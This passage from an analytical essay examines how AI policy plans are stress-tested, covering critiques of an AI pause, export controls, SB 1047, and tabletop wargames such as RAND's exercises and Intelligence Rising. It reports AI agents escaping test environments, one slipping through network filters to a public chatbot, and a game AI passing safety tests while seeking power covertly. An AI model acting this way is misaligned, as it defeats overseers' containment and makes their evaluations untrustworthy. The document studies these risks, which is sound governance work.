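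Belrose also thought that GPT-4 was already about as well aligned as anyone could imagine. Events in 2026 give more reason to worry about its successors. LawAI reports that within a few weeks, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute all disclosed serious failures to contain AI agents. In one, OpenAI agents escaped their test environment and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. These failures suggest that researchers still have plenty to learn from existing models, so a pause would be less wasteful than Belrose feared. But they also support her view that people discover problems by building and testing stronger systems.

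### The overhang

The second path depends on a hardware overhang, the gap between what developers could train with the latest chips and what they have actually trained. Belrose expects chips' performance per dollar to keep doubling every two and a half years, so it would grow by a factor of 2^(t/2.5) during a pause of *t* years. That factor is 16 after ten years and 256 after twenty, but only 1.15 after six months and about 1.7 after two years. Better training methods and larger budgets could add to the jump in capabilities after a pause, but the problem is much smaller for a short pause than her figures suggest.

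AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* describes a search through several hundred graphs of technical progress for an externally imposed pause followed by rapid catching up. Only the land speed record came close. Significant progress stopped in 1939 because of the Second World War and didn't resume until 1963. Meanwhile, engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft, and once somebody put one in a car, the record rose very quickly for two years without quite reaching its old trend.

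AI Impacts gives several reasons why such cases are rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely, investors and talented people leave a restricted field, and the ban reduces demand for the technology's inputs. These reasons make an overhang less likely to be the default result. But if governments seldom lift bans completely, there are also few historical examples of what happens when they do.

There is some disagreement about whether chips would keep improving so fast. A commenter on *Against argument from overhang risk* argued that they would, because people buy chips for video games and for running existing models as well as for training new ones. The point about games is weaker now that AI buyers matter so much to chipmakers, but demand for chips to run existing models has kept growing.

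The post *Against "argument from overhang risk"* distinguishes the claim that an overhang would make a pause harmful from the claim that it would make a pause less helpful. Even if progress fully caught up after a pause, it would only return to the old trend, so the most dangerous systems wouldn't arrive earlier than they would have without the pause. To show that a pause would be harmful overall, a critic has to argue that the added danger of sudden rather than steady progress outweighs the benefit of extra time to prepare.

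### Flight, and whether other countries would join

Belrose's third path is easy to believe if one country pauses alone. She predicts that careless researchers would work remotely for foreign companies, and that other governments would try to overtake the country during the pause. The replies mostly concern whether a pause could include those governments. Alexander reports that David Manheim, another participant, cited arms limitation treaties and the bans on human cloning and ozone-destroying chemicals as partial successes.

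Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, uses a simple example in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* to show that countries might not have to race. Suppose the risk of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if both hold back. You would rather win if the rival is racing, but if it is holding back, racing would raise the risk from 10% to 50%, so you have good reason to hold back too. Each country's restraint then depends on trusting the other to hold back. Carlsmith acknowledges that this fails if one government doesn't believe in the danger, because it will race anyway.

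Belrose's second and third paths partly exclude each other. A large overhang builds up only if nobody uses the better chips, but if research moves abroad, somebody there will be using them. The paused countries might still advance quickly when they restarted, but largely to a level that others had already reached. Similarly, opponents of a pause worry both that governments would lift it too abruptly and that they would never lift it. Either could happen, but not both, so adding the two harms together would overstate the risk.

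One critic accused Belrose of attacking a straw man, because advocates saw a pause as a stopgap before stronger international rules. Belrose answered that calling it a stopgap doesn't guarantee those rules will follow. She is right that a red team should attack the policy governments would probably adopt, even if its advocates want something better. But she must then defend her own forecast of what governments would do, and she admits that some of her predictions are probably wrong.

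### How export controls might backfire

Stimson Center's *Hybrid AI and Human Red Teams*, by David Bray, proposes that a standing team of people and AI systems attack every US technology policy before the government issues it. He gives three examples of countries turning American controls to their own advantage:

- Evasion. Iran obtained restricted goods through front companies and intermediaries in other countries, then used the same networks to help other governments get round controls.
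- Substitution. Russia marketed its RD-180 rocket engine to foreign buyers as coming with fewer restrictions than American technology.
- Retaliation. After the United States restricted exports of advanced chips, China restricted gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers need.

These categories are useful for a red team, but they don't show that the controls did more harm than good. Evasion usually means that a control achieves less than intended. A control backfires only if the smuggling network carries goods that would otherwise have been harder to get. Bray suggests this happened with Iran but doesn't try to measure it. The Russian example is odd because the RD-180 is best known for powering an American rocket, the Atlas V.

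China's restrictions could well have been retaliation, but their timing alone doesn't prove it, and China cited national security. Bray also writes that a red team "could have predicted" such responses. That claim is easy to make in hindsight, and he describes no trial in which a team read a draft control and recorded its predictions beforehand.

China's new draft export controls offer a chance to run an adversarial reading. The draft, proposed on 16 October 2026, covers 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft restricts deploying listed models overseas but not accessing them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It also exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers. China's commerce ministry said that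 most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance until the final list takes effect.

This is roughly what one would expect from Bray's account of countries copying American controls. But a government that mainly wanted to hurt American users probably wouldn't let them use its models online. China may simply want to keep valuable technology at home, as the United States does. A red team could list now the ways it expects foreign companies to use the exemptions, then check the list in a year.

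In the usual account of how American chip controls could fail, China loses access to the best chips, its government and companies spend more on domestic ones, those chips become good enough, and the United States loses both sales and influence. In 2023, Alexander expected that denying China chips would slow it only a little, and that Chinese chips would eventually be good enough.

Carlsmith points out that frontier AI depends on a very specific chip supply chain, which gives governments leverage over anyone who wants to build it. If export controls speed up the development of a second supply chain, they also reduce the leverage that governments might later need for an agreement to pause. Supporters of the controls can reply that China wanted its own chips anyway, and that even a few years' delay could be valuable.

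The gap between the two countries' models doesn't show whether the export controls are working. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) puts China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best model with downloadable weights, about three months behind the best public closed models on 3 December. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) found a wider gap in cybersecurity for models of this kind. An opponent of the controls could cite three months as proof of failure, while a supporter could say there would be no gap without them, and nobody can observe what would have happened. The comparison also leaves out models that companies haven't released. Chinese developers may have narrowed the gap by copying, so a small gap is little evidence that they have enough chips. Better evidence would be whether they are cutting or delaying training runs for lack of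 chips, and whether China is producing its own chips faster than it had planned before the controls.

### Telling a failure path from advocacy

Most of these attacks come from people who already opposed the policy, so planners have to separate the real faults from the exaggerated ones.

A critic's prediction is more useful when it includes steps that others can test. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm, opened a letter to Wiener by predicting that SB 1047 would hinder innovation and weaken America's position in technology. That prediction is hard to assess without such steps. Representative Zoe Lofgren gave some in a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats. She argued that the bill would make developers liable for other people's misuse of their models, so they would stop releasing open-source models and smaller companies would lose access. She also objected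 to compulsory kill switches, and Wiener could answer that point directly because the duty covered only models in the developer's possession.

A careful critic also says what could prevent the scenarios they describe. Chilson does this when he admits that the word "transmit" makes his second scenario harder, and he acknowledges that the amended bill is "much less authoritarian". But he doesn't discuss the board's power to reject regulations. He also speculates about the race and wealth of the bill's supporters, which is irrelevant to what a prosecutor could do with it. He gives no calculation for his prediction that the bill would delay frontier models by three to six months.

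Planners can ask a critic which change would answer the objection. If the critic would oppose the bill regardless of any changes, the failure the critic describes may still be real, and planners should fix it if they can, but they shouldn't expect the fix to win any support.

Chilson's argument is weakest when the same test is applied to his preferred alternative. He thinks ordinary liability and consumer protection law already deal with the risks. Yet his evidence that officials abuse broad wording comes from consumer protection law, which the FTC used in 2026 to investigate AI companies. If he is right about how enforcers behave, rejecting SB 1047 left developers with much the same exposure to ambitious prosecutors, who could use a different statute.

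Supporters of a policy can be just as vague. In a statement released by the California State Senate, Calvin called the veto an "unnecessary and dangerous gamble with the public's safety". A red team could also ask him which disaster he had in mind, which model would be involved, and what the bill would have made somebody do differently. One reader of Chilson's essay suggested a non-partisan foundation to red-team legislation. Such a body would be most useful if it scrutinized the option of having no law just as hard.

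### Compared with doing nothing

Few attacks of this kind compare the harm they describe with the harm of not having the policy. A California Legislature analysis of SB 53 quotes the International AI Safety Report on both dangers: early measures may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared.

Chilson expected SB 1047 to impose tens of millions of dollars in compliance and auditing costs. If that means $50 million a year, the bill would pay for itself by preventing one $500 million disaster every ten years. This rough comparison leaves out losses from delaying useful models, which could be much larger, and deaths in a mass-casualty disaster. Chilson instead called the bill's effect on safety "unknowable", partly because the threat was "deeply hypothetical". That is harder to maintain after the containment failures of 2026, though none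 of them came close to the bill's definition of critical harm.

Belrose puts the burden of proof on advocates of a pause, because governments don't pause most new technologies. A reader of a version of her essay posted on LessWrong replied that most technologies carry almost no risk of catastrophe. At the end of the essay, Belrose compares the futures with and without a pause, but only by reporting that she feels more afraid when she imagines the one with a pause. That is weak evidence, because imagining an event can easily make it seem more likely. When the economists Acemoglu and Lensman considered whether to slow AI down, they noted that there was little economic analysis of the question.

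Carlsmith compares the options for an ideal pause with no side effects. About 0.75% of people die each year, and he puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI at 0.1%. Even if safe superintelligence would end both, he finds another year's delay worthwhile if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by enough. The reduction needed is 0.1 percentage points for people who care mainly about humanity's survival and 1 percentage point for those who care mainly about people alive today.

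Belrose's objections can go into the same calculation. Suppose that a year's pause lowers the risk by 2 points through better safety research but raises it by 1.5 points by driving development abroad. The net reduction of half a point is enough to justify the pause if the goal is humanity's long-term survival, but not if the goal is to benefit people alive today. Both inputs are invented, and Belrose doesn't estimate either one.

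## Tabletop exercises on AI strategy

A tabletop exercise is a discussion-based simulation in which other people play the governments and companies involved, so the planner does not have to guess every response, as a critic reading a law alone would. Exercises on AI strategy typically last two to six hours.

### How an exercise tests a plan

The organisers write a scenario describing the starting situation and give each player a role with its own aims and powers. Play proceeds in rounds, and a round can represent a week or a couple of years. After each round, somebody may have to decide the results of the players' moves. This is called adjudication, and it can rely on fixed rules, dice or a facilitator's judgment. In the debrief at the end, players discuss what they did and what they wish they had been able to do.

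Suppose that an exercise tests the example goal, an independent audit before every frontier release, with an invented scenario set in March 2028. A developer has a new model that is very good at repairing flaws in software, and an auditor is four weeks into a ten-week examination of it. Then criminals start shutting down hospitals' computers. The health minister wants hospitals to have the model that day, and the developer is eager to supply it, but the auditor can't yet vouch for it. The regulator finds no rule on emergencies, and the players spend most of the round arguing about who can authorise an exception. The minister eventually authorises one without settling that question, and the facilitator rules that the courts let it stand. In the next round, three other developers seek the same exception, saying that their unaudited models can also repair software.

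In the debrief, the drafters agree that the law must specify who can grant an emergency exception and how long it lasts. The pre-mortem had already covered a minister who grants exemptions to please voters, but not one who has a good reason. In this exercise the rule breaks down even though everyone is trying to do their job, whereas most players in the red team's game wanted to get around the rule or discredit it.

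### RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises

RAND has used an exercise format called "The Day After" for decades, at first mainly to study nuclear proliferation. RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* describes a version about attacks on computer networks. RAND researchers ran it six times between January and June 1995, revising it as they went.

In the AGI version, 10 to 16 people usually play the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president on security. A facilitator plays the national security adviser. The session takes two hours and needs no preparation. The scenario is set at most 18 months in the future, and players assume that, apart from the crisis, politics and technology are much as they are now. An expert briefs them, they discuss options that their imaginary staffs have drawn up, and they recommend a course of action.

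In the second turn the crisis usually gets worse, and at the end the facilitator asks players what they now think of their first decisions. Some groups also work backwards to identify what the government could have done beforehand, which is close to a pre-mortem.

RAND writes both turns in advance, so nothing players decide in the first can prevent the second. This keeps the exercise short and easy to repeat, but it also means the exercise can show what players want to do and not whether it would have worked.

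By October 2025, according to Rich Girven of RAND, his team had completed 52 runs across nine scenarios, with more than 1,400 player-hours. At two hours each, that makes about 700 places at the table, or 13 to 14 per run. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the number of simulations in the hundreds. One of the nine scenarios is called Cyber Surprise, and Girven promised a separate report on it. Three others, and a similar exercise that RAND Europe ran for officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France, look like this:

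| Scenario | Crisis | Runs | Players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Moonshots | China starts a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months; then a leading US company announces that it has got there and asks for government support | 6 | About 60–96 |
| Robot Insurgency | A cyberattack of unknown origin kills 26 people in Los Angeles; a week later, the attackers turn out to be uncontrolled AI agents that are spreading worldwide | 4 | 50 |
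| Viral Uplift | Somebody accidentally releases a virus designed with AI, which causes a pandemic; states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons | 10 | 119 |
| FlowGPT (Europe) | Criminals use a government-backed AI model for cyberattacks; then an equally capable model with few safeguards appears, and anyone can download it | 3 | 45–60 |

The figure for Two Moonshots is an estimate from the usual size of a group.

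### What players meant by AGI

Players in the Two Moonshots exercise gave conflicting advice. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) attributes much of the conflict to players' different definitions of "AGI", which affected how much time they thought the government had and therefore what they recommended.

The word has at least two common meanings. As Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) explain in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, some people mean an AI that can do every intellectual task at least as well as a person, while others emphasise an AI's ability to reach superhuman levels rapidly. If the company in the scenario has the second kind, within months rivals might be unable to catch up with whoever owns it, so the president would have to act before agencies had finished commenting on each other's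 drafts. If the AI is only as good as a capable employee, a rival that matches it a year later may have lost very little, and the government has time to check the company's claim.

Players who believed that the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual processes. They were also more willing to consider steps that could destabilize relations with China. Players also disagreed about which danger was worse. Those most worried about falling behind China wanted to speed up American development or hold back China's, while those most worried about safety were prepared to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing.

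So two officials could accept every fact in the briefing and still give the president opposite advice, perhaps without noticing that they were using the same word to mean different things. Agreeing on a definition beforehand would help, but officials would still have to assess whether the advantage would last, and players wanted the government to be able to do that quickly.

They also wanted a way to judge technical claims, because both halves of the crisis depend on one. China's programme assumes that AGI is possible within a year. The American company claims to have crossed the threshold just as it asks for help, so it has an obvious reason to choose a low one.

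### Missing powers and unclear authority

In Robot Insurgency, the attack hits driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. Players in all four runs wanted to switch off whatever the attacker might control, and realised that the US government was poorly equipped to do it. They didn't know which systems were most at risk, and they would have needed help from the companies that make and run them, some of them foreign. Some players suggested building physical shutdown switches into the machines, since an attacker might have compromised the software. Others worried about how such switches would affect security and civil rights.

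The players also found that their best response depended on who was behind the attack. If it was China, they regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted to prepare for a move in the Taiwan Strait. If it was uncontrolled AI agents, they wanted China's help to lock down networks before the agents spread. A government can't easily do both at once, so the players looked for steps that made sense whoever was to blame, such as hardening military communications and isolating data centres that might be compromised. They also wanted a back channel to China already in place when the crisis began.

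In one run, players pointed out that the response required coordinating with companies, allies and the public over telecommunications networks that the AI agents had probably taken over. In the terms of assumption-based planning, the response depended on a load-bearing, vulnerable assumption that those networks would be usable. Players can notice this without any special method once they have to imagine making the call.

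*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the players' highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. The players were less sure whether the government should restrict AI models or focus on the people who might misuse them. Surveillance is useful under either policy, which may be partly why they favored it.

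The European exercise is the most relevant to audits. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that senior officials, playing cabinet ministers, spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis because nobody had agreed beforehand what would count as one. They had no trustworthy way to assess the risks of FlowGPT, the model that criminals were using, so they depended on what its developer chose to tell them. An independent examination before release might have given them better information.

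But the same exercise suggests a way the audit goal could fail. In the scenario, the government had publicly backed and funded FlowGPT's developer, so acting against the company would have meant admitting a mistake and damaging an asset the country regarded as strategic. The earlier red-team game included a regulator who wanted the law to fail, but not a minister who wanted it to succeed and had too much at stake to enforce it against one particular company. The second turn then introduced an equally capable model outside the government's reach, which is the failure already listed under the rule's scope in the table of assumptions.

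### Intelligence Rising

In another game, Intelligence Rising, players' actions in one turn change the world they face in the next. In the basic version, two teams play governments, usually the United States and China, and two play technology companies. Each turn covers two years. Each team gets two policy actions, which can be anything the players think of, and decides where to direct its AI research. Teams commit to their moves before learning what the others have done, and they can keep some moves secret.

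A facilitator works out the consequences using each team's scores for soft, hard and cyber power, dice, and a good deal of judgment. The game leads towards "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) covers 43 games played over almost 200 hours between September 2020 and July 2024. When research was public, the companies almost always raced. They told governments how important safety was and then neglected it until the end. Theft of AI models or research secrets was one of the most common events. In quite a few games, the losing side attacked the leader to stop it finishing first. In about a third of the most recent games, competition for chips led China to seize Taiwan's chip factories.

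The facilitators found that good outcomes nearly always required rivals to coordinate. Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or build the most advanced AI together, and at least one party usually broke it. Players had the best chance when they recognised the problem early, built trust over several years and signed a treaty with strict verification. Pausing before the most advanced AI existed also tended to help.

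However, once the AI was ready, no team in the 43 games delayed deployment because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitator explicitly offered the choice in almost every game and many players knew the safety arguments well. This is a problem for the audit goal, which depends on people holding back a finished model. The facilitators note that companies' frequent deception is a good argument for rigorous audits, but teams rarely spent an action on them.

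These findings rest on the facilitators' recollection. They were supposed to fill in a form after each game but did so for only 17 of the 43. They also wrote client reports for about a quarter of the games. Each of the three facilitators then reread their own forms and listed what they remembered, and a colleague who hadn't run any of the games led a session to group the answers. Phrases such as "quite a few games" are therefore about as precise as the evidence allows. People also tend to remember dramatic events, such as a nuclear war, better than sensible compromises.

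Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge these problems. The three facilitators helped design the game, decided what happened in it and wrote the paper. They also compared notes regularly, so their matching recollections are weaker evidence than three independent ones would be. The players were a narrow group, mostly young, well educated and from Europe or North America. At least 39 of the games included somebody who worked on AI or was training to. The facilitators think this made the play more realistic, and it may have, but it also means that many players already knew the usual story of an AI race.

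This narrowness matters most for China. Players who represented China generally made safety a priority, and over the years the facilitators grew more accepting of a Chinese victory, provided that an agreement protected Western countries' autonomy. But many players were more comfortable in Western roles, and the facilitators doubt that players who feel confident in a role necessarily play it accurately. The games are better evidence of how educated Westerners think the Chinese government would behave than of how it would actually behave.

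### The AI Futures Project's game

The AI Futures Project has turned its *AI 2027* forecast into a game in which someone plays the AI. The version in *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, from the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance, starts in January 2028, just after a leading American company has built an AI that can work like a remote employee. Other players represent the US government, China, the press and the public, with separate roles for the company's leaders and its safety team.

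In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Steven Adler describes playing the AI. He began by rolling dice to help determine the AI's goals, which could match its developer's, conflict with them or do a bit of both. Each 30-minute round represented a few months of the forecast, and the AI became more capable as the rounds passed. Adler notes that he isn't a superintelligence, so his plans were probably worse than a real one's would be.

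One participant describes playing two versions. In the first, the US government was more worried about AI and more competent than the participant expects it to be in reality. It led an international agreement to pause for as long as possible, and the humans won easily. In the second, the Chinese government was the worried and competent one, but it considered both human extinction and American dominance unacceptable, and the AIs won easily.

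The participant attributes this to leverage. If talks fail, the United States can fall back on winning the race and accepting some risk that AI takes over, so China has good reason to accept almost any American offer that gives it a share of the future. In the first game, China made a counterproposal, but even economic partners such as Brazil wouldn't support it because they were afraid of opposing the United States. When China seeks a pause, it can't make a comparable threat because it has less computing power, and it has little to offer an American government that isn't worried about AI.

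Two games can't establish that this made the difference, because the players were different and the AI's goals depend partly on chance. An organiser thinks that China played too cautiously and would like to try again with a bolder team. China also had little time, because the game started about nine months before superintelligence. But readers can judge the explanation without the game by asking what China would offer Washington in a treaty. If there is no good answer, a plan for China to initiate one has a gap.

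The China game also produced two complications that a planner might not have thought of. American companies tested their AI for flagrantly harmful behaviour, which it would have avoided anyway, and so missed that it was seeking power in less obvious ways. An auditor could make the same mistake and truthfully report that the model had passed. Later, missile strikes destroyed many of the world's data centres. This made Taiwan more important, because each month's new chips were now a larger share of the world's remaining supply.

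### Animal advocates in 2029

Sentient Futures' *AGI × Animals Wargame* describes the same exercise adapted to examine whether the animal movement's tactics would still work as AI advanced. Nineteen of the movement's leaders played for three hours in Warsaw in September 2025. They took the parts of governments, AI companies, meat producers, advocates, funders and journalists.

The scenario opens in January 2029. China is introducing Golden Wing, an AI system for raising caged chickens, domestically and in parts of Africa. After the second of the four rounds, American companies achieve AGI.

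| Tactic | What happened |
|---|---|
| Mass campaigns against Golden Wing in Africa | Little effect on consumers, because the chicken was cheap and available |
| An undercover investigation in China | It failed |
| A strike by vegan employees of an AI company | It worked briefly, until AGI made the strikers replaceable and the US government ordered the company to fire them |
| Agreeing on welfare measures with meat producers | Work began, then lost momentum without laws or retailers' commitments behind it |
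| An early coalition of welfare and rights groups | It helped them survive when funders withdrew and some groups lost their tax-exempt status |
| Early friendships with staff at AI companies | The staff grew rich and gave the movement hundreds of millions of dollars |

The most instructive case is the strike, whose power depended on the company needing those employees. It did need them when the advocates planned the strike, but soon afterwards it no longer did. Any plan that relies on pressure from AI companies' staff, including a plan to make their employers safer, rests on the same assumption. In another case, the European Union blocked Golden Wing chicken, and China gained access to the market by offering a cage-free version. Advocates could see that as a small victory or as a way round the rule, depending on how the chickens lived.

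One participant wrote that the animal organisations had been "woefully underprepared" and that probably none had worked out a proper strategy beforehand, so the game tested the movement's habits more than its plans. A group that had first written down its strategy and the assumptions behind it could have compared them afterwards with what it did in the game.

Some of the organisers' conclusions go further than the evidence. They write that relationships with AI companies "proved essential" to funding and legitimacy, but in a game the donations arrive because a player decides to donate. A donor in the game also tried to assassinate the US president, and the day after they played, an assassin killed the political activist Charlie Kirk. The organisers took this as a sign that the game's more outrageous events were less implausible than they had seemed, but this grim coincidence doesn't make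 the rest of the story any more likely.

### What a game is evidence of

A missing power is the most reliable finding from a tabletop exercise, because someone can check it afterwards. A lawyer can establish whether the US government may order a robot maker to switch off its products, and an engineer can establish whether the company could comply. Neither answer depends on whether rogue AI agents will ever attack Los Angeles. Similarly, if nobody can name the official who declares an AI emergency, authority is unclear even if the emergency in the exercise is unlikely.

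An unexpected move takes more judgment to interpret. China's cage-free chicken matters if a real exporter could do something similar, which people who know the trade can judge. The absence of a move is much weaker evidence. When a reader of *AI 2027* suggested several strategies missing from the story, someone from the project agreed that they were plausible but said none had come up in its wargames, perhaps because the players lacked imagination.

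Games can't supply probabilities. Robot Insurgency begins with an attack, so even a thousand runs wouldn't show how likely an attack is. Counting how often players raise an idea can also mislead when there are few runs. If half of all groups would think of a particular measure, there is a one in 16 chance that every group in a set of four will. With dozens of possible measures, one or two will probably come up in all four runs by chance.

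Players are poor stand-ins for real leaders. RAND asks them to represent the interests of their post without imitating anyone who has held it. Of the 50 players in Robot Insurgency, 17 were current or former government officials, and seven of those had been senior principals. The third run had no principals, and nine of its 12 players were junior analysts. Smith and colleagues wanted a broad range of people because the problem is so uncertain. An official may know that her department has no authority to shut down a power station, but she can only guess what a president would do, though perhaps better than most people. In Intelligence Rising, even American players found it hard to switch from playing a president of one party to playing a president of the other.

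### How far the rules decide the result

Designers have to decide how the game's world works before anyone plays, and some of their decisions are later reported as findings. Intelligence Rising has several examples.

| Finding | What the rules contribute |
|---|---|
| Governments react too late | Companies race ahead and create problems unless governments act early; each team has only two policy actions a turn |
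| Parties break treaties | In some games, the facilitator privately asks each party whether it will comply or defect |
| Elections disrupt American policy | The US team faces an election every second turn, and a dice roll helps decide it |
| Countries accumulate power and use it | Soft, hard and cyber power all count towards winning |
| AI advances startlingly fast | The designers made progress faster than they themselves expected |

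The designers presumably wrote the rules to reflect how they believed the world works, and they may be right. But these findings shouldn't make a reader who already shared that belief more confident in it. The reluctance to delay deployment is more informative, since the rules allowed teams to wait and the facilitator reminded them that they could. Even so, several teams often reached the most advanced AI on the final turn, when there was no later turn in which they could benefit from waiting.

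The shorter exercises have the same difficulty. RAND withheld the attacker's identity in the first turn of Robot Insurgency, so players predictably wanted to know who was responsible. It was less predictable that their responses would conflict. Notetakers also recorded needs that players only implied, so the notes may reflect the analysts' own views. Every run of the animal exercise ended with the United States and China close to war, but all the runs were based on the *AI 2027* game. Sentient Futures would now make players devote more of their moves to animals and fewer to the AI race.

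Girven describes the aim of RAND's exercises as "not prediction but preparedness", and Sentient Futures offers its results as a starting point for exploring strategies. These are good defences of a finding that an actor lacks a power it needs, but weaker defences of a claim about what AI races lead to, which is a prediction whatever its author calls it.

Another reply is that a simplification can be accurate enough. A critic of the AI Futures game expected the future to contain thousands or millions of AIs with separate goals, not the handful that the game follows. The organiser answered that a few of them would hold nearly all the power. In that game, the five largest groups of AIs controlled roughly 90% of the computing power, money and access to important people, so the rest could cause trouble without changing much. This argument is reasonable, but it relies on a distribution of computing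 power that the designers also chose.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues wrote rapid AI progress into their exercise's rules so that players would take the possibility seriously. Real AI systems have since advanced at a pace closer to the exercise's than to their own median estimates. This supports their technology diagram, but it isn't evidence about whether governments break treaties.

Changing one condition at a time would reveal more about how the rules affect the results. Smith and colleagues propose running Robot Insurgency again with players who can quickly identify the attacker, or with better-protected infrastructure, to see how much each change helps. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* describes a crisis game between AI players in which the designers first changed the balance of weapons and then one side's objective. The same method could work for games about treaties. If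 players defect only when a facilitator takes them aside and asks, then the question is largely causing the defections.

Changing one condition leaves a game's other rules in place, so Gruetzemacher and colleagues want teams in other parts of the world to build and run their own games. The organiser of the AI Futures game likewise invited the critic to write a variant. Simpler games might be enough for some purposes. One person who played the AI Futures game, which lasted more than six hours, thought they had learned about as much from a different game that took 90 minutes. In both, they were frustrated that clever strategies depended on a game master's hurried decisions.

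Another commentator worries that designers have too much freedom in arranging a scenario, and prefers to have students play through a historical event several times so that the organisers can compare the results with what happened. No past event closely resembles the arrival of AGI, but parts of the problem have precedents. A team that wanted to test the audit goal could first set its game in 2002, when Congress tightened the rules for company auditors after the Enron scandal, and see whether the players' accounting firms behaved like the real ones.

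## Whether plans changed, and what events showed

Dewar and colleagues admitted in 1993 that observing a single plan can't prove that a planning method works unless someone runs a competing plan alongside it.

A proper trial would also need many plans. Suppose half of all plans fail and a good stress test would cut this to 40%. A researcher who assigned the tests at random would need nearly 400 tested plans, and as many untested ones, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. If the tests cut the failure rate to 25%, fewer than 60 of each would be enough, but that is still far more than the number of national laws on frontier AI.

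OpenAI and Anthropic have followed different safety plans since 2023, but comparing their outcomes wouldn't necessarily show which plan was better, because the companies also differ in their models, staff and luck. A more modest check is whether critics identified a plan's weaknesses before events exposed them.

### Why a vague warning looks like a hit

No event would have counted against a warning in 2023 that AI companies would put competition before safety. Someone who gave that warning could have felt vindicated in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped a promise to pause. When OpenAI stopped training its best models for safety reasons in September, they could have said that the company was only protecting its reputation.

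Critics also benefit from issuing many warnings. A critic who publishes 20 unrelated warnings, each with a 10% chance of coming true, has an 88% chance of being right at least once, and people will forget the warnings that were wrong.

Officials can also make an event look more predictable than it was. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, from November 2026, calls the July attack on Hugging Face by escaped OpenAI agents "entirely foreseeable", which is easier to claim four months after the attack. The complaint also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had already escaped. This allegation is much better evidence that the attack was foreseeable, because dated logs could confirm it.

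A warning should count only if the critic published it before the event, with a date anyone can check, and made it specific enough for a stranger to judge whether it came true. Even then, it shows only that somebody saw the weakness, not that a formal method helped them see it.

### Will a developer stop on its own?

Many plans assume that an AI company will stop if its models become too dangerous. Anthropic promised something like this in 2023. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company's commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it couldn't keep up with its own safety procedures. Anthropic removed the commitment on 24 February 2026. One executive said unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid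 slowing development*.

Anthropic's longer explanation (2026) amounts to a review of the company's own assumptions, some of which had held. The policy had pushed the company to build better safeguards, and within months OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks. But Anthropic had also hoped that evidence that a model had crossed a danger threshold would help persuade other companies and governments to act, and its staff often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed one. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests weren't enough to show that it was high. A laboratory trial took so long that more powerful models were available by the time it ended.

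Governments hadn't helped much either, though some of the later safeguards depended on them. Anthropic cites a RAND report that found the highest standard of security for a model's weights was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. Anthropic says it recognised from the start that it might be unable to meet the hardest requirements alone, and hoped governments would be ready to coordinate by the time those requirements applied. That hope was a load-bearing assumption, and in its account Anthropic mentions no hedge against its failure. But the account dates from 2026, so it can't count as an early warning.

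The game Intelligence Rising comes closer. In 43 games up to July 2024, no team delayed deploying the most advanced AI because of imminent safety concerns. The facilitators published this finding before Anthropic changed its policy, but it is about releasing a finished system, while Anthropic's promise was about training.

OpenAI then paused some training and halted a model release, though no team in the 43 games had done anything like that. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn from rewards, on the company's latest models intended for release. The company also kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold. A broader pause in training and evaluating its most capable models lasted from 20 September to 1 October, according to EconoTimes'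 *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). On 28 September the company also halted the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it had done poorly in safety tests, according to Walker's *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (2026).

The September pause followed a fault that OpenAI could find and fix. An agent that was supposed to search a stored copy of the web found a gap in the network's filters and reached a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that "our safety case assumed" the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough. The first assumption was wrong, but monitoring detected the access, and OpenAI stopped work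 until it had checked the repair and tested the system again with its own attacks.

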